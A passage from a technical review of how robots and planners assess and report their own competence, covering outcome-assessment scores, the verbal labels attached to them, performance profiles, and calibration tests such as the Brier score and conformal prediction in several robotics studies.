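GOA solves the problems of scaling and shaping as long as the policy stays the same. Rescaling or shaping the rewards then doesn't affect where the truck goes or when it arrives, so P(z) is unchanged. The user can also combine several measures in one ranking, such as, from worst to best, capture, late delivery, on-time delivery with crushed doughnuts, and on-time delivery with intact doughnuts. Israelsen and colleagues call such a ranking a post hoc utility, a statement of value made after the planner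 has found its policy.

### Splitting a class

A ranking doesn't show how much better one class is than the next, but the formula treats every step as equal. The score therefore depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. If we split the top one of the three classes above into two equally likely classes, "on time" and "early", the numerator becomes 0.2 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.45. The ratio rises from 4 to about 4.8, even though the truck behaves as before.

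| Classes | Success probability | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 70% | 4 | 0.60 |
| Top class split into 2 | 70% | 4.8 | 0.66 |
| Top class split into 10 | 70% | 11.5 | 0.84 |
| Top class split into 100 | 70% | 86.5 | 0.98 |
| Bottom class split into 2 | 70% | 2.7 | 0.45 |

A designer who describes successes in detail but lumps the failures together will get a high score, perhaps unintentionally. This is another form of the reward-scale problem, but it is easier to spot because a supervisor can read a list of classes more easily than a reward function.

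Conlon and colleagues mostly avoided arbitrary classes by giving each percentage point of battery, each second and each target its own class. They add that an evaluator could instead divide the battery range into two bins, 0-50% and 51-100%. This choice can change the score a great deal. If half the runs end with 60% of the battery left and half with 10%, and the user wants at least 51%, the score with two bins is 0. With one class per percentage point, the excess is 0.5 × 10 = 5, the shortfall is 0.5 × 41 = 20.5, and the score is -0.61.

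Both answers are valid. The first treats all failures to keep a reserve as equally bad, and the second treats a nearly empty battery as much worse than a half-full one. To compare tasks, the evaluator should fix the classes before seeing results and use the same ones for every task. Setting every weight to 1 gives the odds version, which splitting a class can change only if that class contains both acceptable and unacceptable outcomes.

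Covering every outcome also takes some care. A drone that never reaches a target has no arrival time, so a list of arrival times needs an extra class at the bottom for that case. How far below the others to place this class is again a judgement about value.

### Separate scores for separate outcomes

Conlon and colleagues computed three scores for the drone from the same 25 rollouts: one for remaining battery, one for the time to the first of six targets, and one for the number of targets visited. They did this for calm air and for a constant wind of about 7 metres per second.

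| Question | Calm | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| At least 40% battery left? | very good | very bad |
| First target within 20 seconds? | very good | very good |
| At least three targets? | very good | even chance |
| At least four targets? | very bad | very bad |

A commander who only needs a quick look at one site could fly in either weather, but one who needs the drone back with a reserve should wait. A single combined score would not show this difference.

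Separate scores don't show how often the good results occur together. If a drone has an 80% chance of keeping its reserve and an 80% chance of visiting three targets, its chance of doing both in one flight can be anything from 60% to 80%. The range widens with more requirements. Each rollout records a whole flight, so the planner can also report the share of rollouts that meet every requirement.

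### From numbers to words

Most of the reports users received contained words instead of scores. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), for example, a simulated robot reported that it had "good confidence in navigating to the goal". *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) used the same five labels for a ground robot, with cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 1. Converted to the scale from -1 to 1, those cut-offs match the ones in the drone paper, except that one passage of the drone paper puts the border between "bad" and "fair" at -0.1.

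| Label | Simulated grid robot (2022) | Ground robot (2024) and drone (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| very bad | below -0.75 | below -0.5 |
| bad | -0.75 to -0.25 | -0.5 to -0.2 |
| fair | -0.25 to 0.25 | -0.2 to 0.2 |
| good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| very good | above 0.75 | above 0.5 |

A score of 0.6 is "good" in the first system and "very good" in the second. "Very good" requires an excess seven times the shortfall in the first system, but only three times in the second. An operator who moved from one robot to the other would have no way of noticing that the label's threshold had changed.

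The printed formulas differ as well. The 2024 paper puts the ratio into a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(-ratio)), without taking its logarithm first. Since the ratio is never negative, the result can't fall below 0.5, and a plan with equal gains and losses gets 0.73, or "good". But in the live demonstration the robot reported "very bad confidence" when a cardboard box blocked its path, so the software probably computed something else. Using the logarithm would give DUPM / (DUPM + DLPM), which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Similarly, the 2022 formula as printed, with its threshold of 0, can't produce a negative score, so the two lowest labels would never appear. Anyone comparing numbers across these papers should recompute them from the rollouts.

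Words that refer to probability cause a different misunderstanding, because readers associate them with frequencies. In the search-and-rescue study, Conlon and colleagues suggest the labels "highly likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "highly unlikely", without cut-offs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, reserves "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%. An order-1 score is not a probability, and the long shot that succeeds once in a hundred runs scores 0.82, which would receive the most favourable label in any of these systems. Probability words don't mislead in this way with the odds version, where a probability of 66% corresponds to a score of 0.32.

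Labels also magnify sampling error near a cut-off. Conlon and colleagues used ten rollouts for each assessment of the ground robot. If the only classes were success and failure, seven successes would give a score of 0.4 and eight would give 0.6, so a different result in one run would change the label from "good" to "very good".

### What changed from one application to the next

Researchers first applied the formula to road networks, and later to grid navigation, search and rescue, a laboratory robot and drones with learned models. For each new use, they had to specify again what to measure and what results to accept.

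| Task | Outcome scored | Standard | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a road network | total reward | at least 0, or arrival within 10 steps | 1,000 or 10,000 |
| Robot on a grid with craters | total reward | at least 0, or arrival within about 100 moves | 100 |
| Ground robot, experiments | driving time | at most 60 seconds | 10 |
| Ground robot, live demonstration | total task time | at most 100 seconds | not the focus |
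| Drone with six targets | battery, first arrival, targets visited | chosen by the user for each | 25 |

The first two rows both use a threshold of 0, but the success rate needed to reach a given score differs between them. The grid robot earned +100 for reaching the goal, -100 for falling into a crater and -1 per move, on a map about 30 squares long and 7 wide. If it typically arrives after 35 moves or falls into a crater after 15, its returns are 65 and -115, and its score is 0 when it succeeds 64% of the time. The truck must succeed 70% of the time for a score of 0 if its deliveries and captures both take four steps.

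The ground robot has two time limits of different lengths, one on driving time and one on total task time. Only total task time includes the pauses in which the robot reassesses itself. In the simulated experiments, one reassessment took about 46 seconds on average. At that speed, a robot with 100 seconds to finish would spend about 92 of them on two reassessments.

The first drone study by Conlon and colleagues used different outcomes, such as holding a given altitude and keeping a sensor on a single target area. Israelsen and colleagues report that the work on learned models by Acharya and colleagues used the odds version across a variety of tasks. That is probably the easiest choice to defend when tasks have little in common.

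The method is general in the sense that its arithmetic works on any ordered outcome, but these applications don't establish a common scale for comparing a drone's competence with a truck's.

### Performance profiles

Researchers who compare learning algorithms have to combine results from dozens of tasks. In the Atari games that many of them use, a good result may be 20 points in one game and 100,000 in another. The usual remedy is the human-normalized score:

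(agent's points - random player's points) / (human's points - random player's points)

Normalized scores give a random player 0 and the human tester 1. Within one game, this only changes the units, so the outcome score stays the same if the threshold is converted too. Normalization matters when researchers pool games. Suppose a random player gets 0 points in each of two games, and a human gets 100 in the first and 10,000 in the second. An agent gets 200 in the first and 9,000 in the second. In raw points, its margins over the human are +100 and -1,000, which give a pooled outcome score of -0.82. The normalized margins are +1 and -0.1, which give a pooled score of 0.82.

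In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, which criticized ranking algorithms by a single average from a handful of training runs. They recommended reporting intervals around every summary and a performance profile, a curve that gives, for each normalized score τ, the fraction of runs that exceed it. The profile was based on the work of Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré, who used similar curves in 2002 to compare optimization software.

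A performance profile is the curve 1 - F(τ), which also appears in the definition of Omega. The gain-loss ratio at any threshold is the area under the profile to the right of the threshold, divided by the area above the profile to the left. If one profile is nowhere below another, its distribution has first-order dominance over the other. Agarwal and colleagues also proposed an "optimality gap", the average amount by which runs fall short of human level, which is the order-1 lower partial moment with a threshold of 1. Unlike the outcome score, it doesn't count how far runs exceed human level, so a huge success in one game can't make up for failure in another.

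In Agarwal and colleagues' work, each run is a newly trained agent, so the spread of scores includes luck in training, while a planner's rollouts repeat one finished policy. They also recommend averaging the middle half of the runs, which suits noisy comparisons between algorithms but would discard the rare disasters that a dispatcher worries about. Researchers have since produced these summaries with the paper's open-source library, and in 2022 Rihab Gorsane and colleagues proposed a similar protocol for teams of cooperating agents.

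A bakery could use the method to compare two planners over many maps. It would score each run on a scale where 0 is a random driver's average return on that map and 1 is a human driver's, then plot the share of runs that score above each level. Normalizing divides by the gap between those two averages, so scores can become extreme on a map where the human does barely better than the random driver. If the random driver averages -1000 and the human -990, a truck that averages -900 gets a normalized score of 10. The plot also averages over maps, so a planner that always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the other half can look the same as one that succeeds half the time on each. The dispatcher could safely use the first planner on the maps where it succeeds, but would need the results for each map to identify them.

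## Checking scores against what the robot then does

With enough rollouts, a planner can calculate the outcome score under its own model as precisely as needed, but only real deliveries can show whether that score is accurate for the real truck. Israelsen and colleagues admit that it is generally hard to tell whether such an assessment is correct, because a machine's perceived competence can differ from its actual competence. In their view, every way of evaluating competence is ultimately a comparison of expected outcomes with observed ones.

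Israelsen and Ahmed compare a trustworthy self-assessment to a well-tuned Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates quantities such as a vehicle's position from noisy sensor data. The filter also estimates how large its errors are likely to be. To test that estimate, engineers first run the filter in simulations where they know the true position, and compare the actual errors with the predicted ones. A filter that predicts errors of about one metre fails the test if its errors are usually about five metres. Engineers then check the filter against real sensor data.

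A similar test of the truck needs many deliveries. If the planner forecasts a 70% chance of success and the gang catches the truck, the forecast may still have been right. The evaluator needs to record a forecast before each delivery and have a rule for scoring the forecasts.

### The Brier score

As a formula, the Brier score is the average of (q - y)² over all the forecasts, where q is the forecast probability of success and y is the result, 1 or 0. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

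p(1 - q)² + (1 - p)q² = p(1 - p) + (q - p)²

The term p(1 - p) comes from chance, and no forecast can reduce it. The term (q - p)² is the penalty for a wrong probability. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper because (q - p)² is zero only when q = p.

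The absolute error |q - y| is not a proper score. When the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of only 0.3. Tuning a planner to reduce this error would make the planner overconfident.

A good Brier score requires more than calibration. Suppose half of all days are calm, with a 90% chance of success, and half are windy, with a 50% chance. A planner that always forecasts 70% is calibrated overall, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. A planner that forecasts 90% on calm days and 50% on windy ones is also calibrated, but its expected score is lower, and therefore better, at 0.17 because it distinguishes the two kinds of day.

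Acharya and colleagues obtained a score of 0.175 with their learned model on the pole-balancing task. If 77% of runs succeeded, always forecasting 77% would also score about 0.18, so the overall success rate is a stricter baseline than a constant forecast of 50%. The result is still the most direct evidence that rollouts from a learned model can predict success, and it supports the odds version of the outcome score, which needs only the probability of success.

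### What to measure at order 1

An outcome score can be converted to a scale from 0 to 1 as (I_O + 1) / 2. The result can be tested as a probability at order 0, where it is the probability of success, but not at order 1, where it is UPM / (UPM + LPM), a share of distance.

In the earlier example, the three outcome classes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and class 2 is the lowest acceptable one, so the probability of success is 0.7. GOA's score of 0.6 converts to 0.8. Using 0.8 as the forecast instead of 0.7 worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22, even though the planner's model is perfect.

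The difference of 0.01 is hard to detect, since an evaluator would need about 340 runs for it to reach twice its standard error. The error is obvious for the long shot that succeeds once in a hundred runs. Its order-1 score converts to a probability of 0.91, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for the true probability.

A fairer test weights each run by its distance from the threshold:

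|z - z*| × (q - y)²

The expected penalty is UPM_1(1 - q)² + LPM_1 q², which is smallest at q = UPM_1 / (UPM_1 + LPM_1), so this rule favours a correct order-1 score just as the Brier score favours a correct probability. In the three-class example, GOA's weights of 1, 1 and 2 replace the distances. The expected penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.8 and 0.255 for 0.7, so the order reverses.

The weighted rule has two drawbacks. Runs with large margins dominate it, so rare results are again a problem. In 50 real runs, the long shot has a 61% chance of never winning, in which case the results would favour a forecast of 0. The rule also can't detect an error that affects gains and losses equally. If the planner predicts an average excess and an average shortfall of 420 each, and both turn out to be 42, the score of 0 is correct but the planner has overestimated the stakes tenfold.

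The evaluator should therefore also compare the predicted excess and shortfall with the observed ones separately. Another option is to test the whole predicted return distribution with the continuous ranked probability score:

∫ [F(t) - 1(z ≤ t)]² dt

Here F(t) is the forecast probability of a return of t or less, z is the actual return, and 1(z ≤ t) is 1 if z ≤ t and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For the short cut, which returns 600 in 70% of runs and -1400 in the rest, the correct forecast has an expected score of 2000 × 0.21 = 420. A forecast of even odds has an expected score of 500. This rule is also proper, and it tests the forecasts behind the whole confidence profile. It doesn't show which part of the distribution is wrong, so the separate comparison of excess and shortfall is still useful.

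### Tests of GOA on a simulated drone

In their 2022 drone study, Conlon and colleagues computed both the reward-based score and GOA from simulated trajectories, using a learned model and an imperfect planner. They concluded that the two scores were useful for assessing and conveying the drone's competence, which is a weaker claim than saying the scores matched the results of later flights.

The 2025 study by Conlon and colleagues has the same limitation. On average, the drone finished with 52% of its battery in calm air and 27% in wind, and GOA was higher in calm air for every reserve between 10% and 70%. But the scores and the outcome distributions came from the same 25 rollouts per wind condition, so they had to agree. A test of prediction would compare the scores with the outcomes of separate missions. Simulating a set of rollouts took about 47 seconds, so another 25 missions per condition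 would have needed little extra computation.

The study also provides little evidence about the learned model's forecasts. Conlon and colleagues trained this network on 40,000 one-minute flights with random actions, and the planner used it to choose the drone's actions. But according to their description of the method, the Gazebo simulator, not the network, determined how the drone then moved. The scores would therefore reflect bad decisions caused by the network's errors, but the simulator would still show the true consequences of those decisions. A planner forecasting with the network alone would not have this advantage.

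### Choosing where to deliver

Conlon and colleagues used their search-and-rescue simulation to test whether GOA leads to better decisions. The map had craters that damaged the robot and dust zones that disturbed its movements. One version of the robot chose among the three goals at random. Another chose the goal with the highest GOA score at the start, and a third could reassess its choice on the way. Each version made 100 attempts on a static map and 100 on a map where the obstacles moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge.

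The third version used a surprise index to decide when to reassess. The index adds up the probabilities of all observations less likely than the one the robot made. For example, if the model gives two, three, four and five craters probabilities of 50%, 45%, 4% and 1%, then seeing four gives an index of 0.01. The robot recomputed its scores whenever the index for craters or dust zones fell below 0.05, then went to the goal with the highest new score.

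On the static map, both versions that used GOA made significantly more deliveries than random choice, with no significant difference between the two. On the changing map, the version that reassessed outperformed both others. This is good evidence that a score computed before departure can go out of date, and that the robot can detect this in time to benefit.

The experiment tests how GOA ranks the goals, not whether its values are calibrated. If every score on the 0-to-1 scale had been halved, the robot would have chosen the same goals and made the same deliveries. Random choice is also a weak baseline. A simple rule, such as picking the goal with the fewest craters along the way, might have done about as well as GOA.

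The conditions were also favourable, because the assessing model was a copy of the simulator with identical dynamics and lacked only the obstacles the robot didn't yet know about. A real robot's model would also have errors in how the wheels grip or how dust affects the sensors, and seeing the obstacles would not correct those.

In a second experiment, Conlon and colleagues gave the robot a single goal and added or removed obstacles at steps 10 and 30. Over 100 runs in each order, confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. This confirms that the score changes in the right direction, but doesn't show whether the size of the change is right.

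According to the project page *Quantifying and communicating in situ changes to robot competency*, the researchers also validated the reassessment method on a live ground vehicle. In the cardboard-box demonstration described earlier, a real robot lowered its reported confidence when something blocked its path. But a calibration test would need many drives with a range of forecasts and a record of how each drive ended.

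In 2025 Conlon and colleagues still listed tests on live aircraft as future work. A ground robot can stop to reassess, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. On their simulated drone, the 47 seconds of computation would have taken most of a 60-second mission.

### DARPA's four criteria

*CAML*, DARPA's summary of its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, describes the goal of getting learning systems to communicate their strategies, the completeness of their training and the factors that influence their actions, as well as their likelihood of success. Route Fifty's *How's my driving?* (2019) reported that the programme's tests would judge the accuracy of a machine's statements about its competence, not people's perception of it. The study of 255 online supervisors, by contrast, measured how people used the scores.

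*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes four criteria and reports results for a system that the authors' company, BAE Systems, built for the programme. A neural network estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. A second system predicted how well the network would do in conditions such as rain, snow or darkness.

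| Criterion | What it measures | BAE Systems' result | Closest test of outcome assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | whether the system identifies the conditions that affect its competence | over 95% | none |
| Correctness | how often it predicts the strategy the machine will use | 90% | none |
| Fidelity | how well its performance estimates match results, using the Brier score | 80% to 99% | pole-balancing forecasts |
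| Reliability | how often the machine meets the operator's requirements | no figure | deliveries in the search-and-rescue simulation |

The drone study doesn't test coverage, because the researchers chose wind as the condition to vary and the drone didn't have to identify it as relevant. The study of the reassessing robot comes slightly closer, since the robot can detect an unexpected number of craters, but the researchers had chosen craters and dust as the conditions for it to monitor.

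In the BAE Systems results, correctness rose from 90% to 100% when the system could predict a distribution over strategies instead of a single one, which is a different task. Fidelity was 80% when the system used a summary of a few combinations of conditions, and 99% when it used all the detail it had learned. A lower Brier score is better, so these percentages must have been converted from it somehow. If fidelity is 1 minus the Brier score, always forecasting 50% would score 75%. If the network also performed acceptably 99% of the time, always forecasting 99% would score 99% without using any information about the conditions. The overall success rate is therefore as important a baseline here as it is for the pole-balancing forecasts.

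### Correcting forecasts with past results

*Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) uses past results to correct a predicted return distribution. It proposes an "autonomy contract", under which a system acts on its own but must alert the user if the probability of reaching a target range of returns drops below an agreed level, such as 99%.

Their method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use held-out data to give forecasts a guarantee without assuming a particular shape of distribution. It has four steps:

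1. Train a model on one set of runs. For any state x and return y, it estimates F̂(y | x), the probability that the final return will be y or less.
2. Take n further runs that the model has not seen. For each, find the percentile at which the actual return fell in the predicted distribution, α_i = F̂(y_i | x_i). If the model is right, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. For a new state, replace the model's probability with a corrected one, F_cal(y) = (number of α_i below F̂(y | x)) / (n + 1) + 1 / (2n + 2).
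4. Subtract the corrected probability at the bottom of the user's range from the one at the top.

Suppose a model gives the truck a 10% chance of a return below 0, but the actual return fell below the model's 10th percentile in 250 of 999 held-out runs. The corrected probability of a return below 0 is then 25%. This lowers the estimated chance of success from 90% to 75% and the odds version of the score from 0.8 to 0.5.

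An earlier method, conformalized quantile regression, corrects the ends of a predicted range in units of return. Guyer and Dietterich show that its 80% and 90% ranges can be identical after the correction, so a user who starts with a range can't find its probability. They avoid this by correcting the percentiles instead.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n held-out runs and the new run is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. The new run's percentile is then equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1, whatever errors the model contains. As a result, returns fall at or below the corrected 10th percentile in 10% of cases, to within 1 / (2n + 2), and the same holds for every other percentile. With 2,500 held-out runs, that margin is 0.02 percentage points.

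However, the guarantee is an average over states and over possible sets of held-out runs. A planner that forecasts 80% for every delivery could satisfy it with a true success rate of 95% by day and 65% by night, if half the deliveries take place at night. With 99 held-out runs, the formal margin is only half a percentage point, but chance differences between sets can easily shift an 80% forecast by four points. Guyer and Dietterich also say that the guarantee does not hold for any specific range a user chooses. The method is therefore a sensible correction for a supervisor with a fixed threshold of 0, but it gives no strict guarantee.

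The guarantee also does not extend to order 1. The corrected distribution always leaves a probability of 1 / (2n + 2) below the lowest predicted return and the same probability above the highest, so the average shortfall would be infinite unless the worst possible return were known.

Guyer and Dietterich tested the method on battles in the video game StarCraft 2 and on a simulated river network invaded by tamarisk trees. In the battles, the enemy received a random number of reinforcements partway through, so the outcome was partly unpredictable at the start. For each task, they used 2,500 episodes for training, 2,500 for calibration and 5,000 for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. The target range covered the middle 80% of the returns in the test set.

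The expected calibration error is the average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency, calculated over bins of similar forecasts and weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. It was 0.013 for StarCraft 2 and 0.004 for the river. Both errors are small, but they combine forecasts from every step of an episode. Near the end, the result is often almost settled and forecasts close to 0 or 1 are easy to get right, so the opening forecasts could be worse than these averages suggest.

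Guyer and Dietterich did not compare the corrected forecasts with the uncorrected ones, so their experiment shows that the final probabilities were good, but not how much the correction helped. It also doesn't test what happens when conditions change. For example, if the gang buys faster motorcycles after the calibration runs, the old and new deliveries are no longer exchangeable.

A planner could in principle apply the same correction to its own rollouts, using real deliveries for calibration. The truck's returns come in steps of 100, so many would tie, but the method requires distinct percentiles. Guyer and Dietterich break ties by adding a tiny random amount to each return. The return for a truck that arrives after exactly ten steps would then fall just below a threshold of 0 about half the time, so the user would need to lower the threshold slightly to count these arrivals as successes.

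### Predicting when a forecast is wrong

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second model that estimates whether a robot's prediction of success or failure is right. Their first-level predictor monitors the assumptions behind the robot's software, such as whether the camera works properly, instead of using rollouts. It looks up how performance changed in past cases with similar violations and predicts success if the estimated probability of success is above 50%.

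The second-level model uses four pieces of information:

- how closely the present situation resembles the past cases
- how confident the first-level predictor is
- the ratio of the robot's cost so far to its predicted final cost
- how much of the task the robot has completed

Cao and colleagues tested both levels on a simulated robot that had to reach its charger and on a physical Sawyer robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks on a table. They reported calibration error and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For a predictor of success, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also tried two standard corrections, Platt calibration and isotonic regression, which adjust the first-level probabilities without reversing their order.

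| Method | Calibration error, simulated robot | Calibration error, Sawyer | AUC, simulated robot | AUC, Sawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level predictor | 9.2% | 24.4% | 0.916 | 0.774 |
| First-level, more training data | 3.9% | 17.1% | 0.985 | 0.886 |
| First-level with Platt calibration | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.911 | 0.774 |
| First-level with isotonic regression | 1.3% | 3.1% | 0.918 | 0.774 |
| Second-level model | 0.7% | 2.6% | 0.939 | 0.948 |

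Platt calibration, which fitted a simple curve to 2,405 samples of past results, cut calibration error on the physical arm from 24.4% to 1.8%. This is probably the most useful result for outcome assessment. More training data helped much less. But the samples come from different moments within each attempt, so they represent far fewer than 2,405 independent attempts. The data also covered only normal operation and one kind of fault, a camera failure, so the same curve might not work for a worn motor.

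The AUC of 0.774 measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, while the AUC of 0.948 measures how well the second-level model separates right predictions from wrong ones. The rise from one to the other is therefore not the improvement in discrimination that Cao and colleagues describe. For example, a robot might always forecast a 60% chance of success and succeed exactly when its camera works. Its AUC for success would be 0.5. A second model that checks the camera could perfectly separate right forecasts of success from wrong ones, for an AUC of 1, while the robot's forecast stayed at 60%. The robot would benefit only if it used the second model to change its prediction, and Cao and colleagues leave the best way of combining the two levels to future work.

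The first-level predictor's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. As the only input to the second-level model, it gave an AUC of 0.567 on the simulated robot and 0.574 on the Sawyer. Adding the similarity to past cases raised these to 0.781 and 0.759. The other two inputs are both zero before a task begins, which is when a supervisor needs the outcome score, so the AUC of 0.948 is probably too optimistic for a decision made then.
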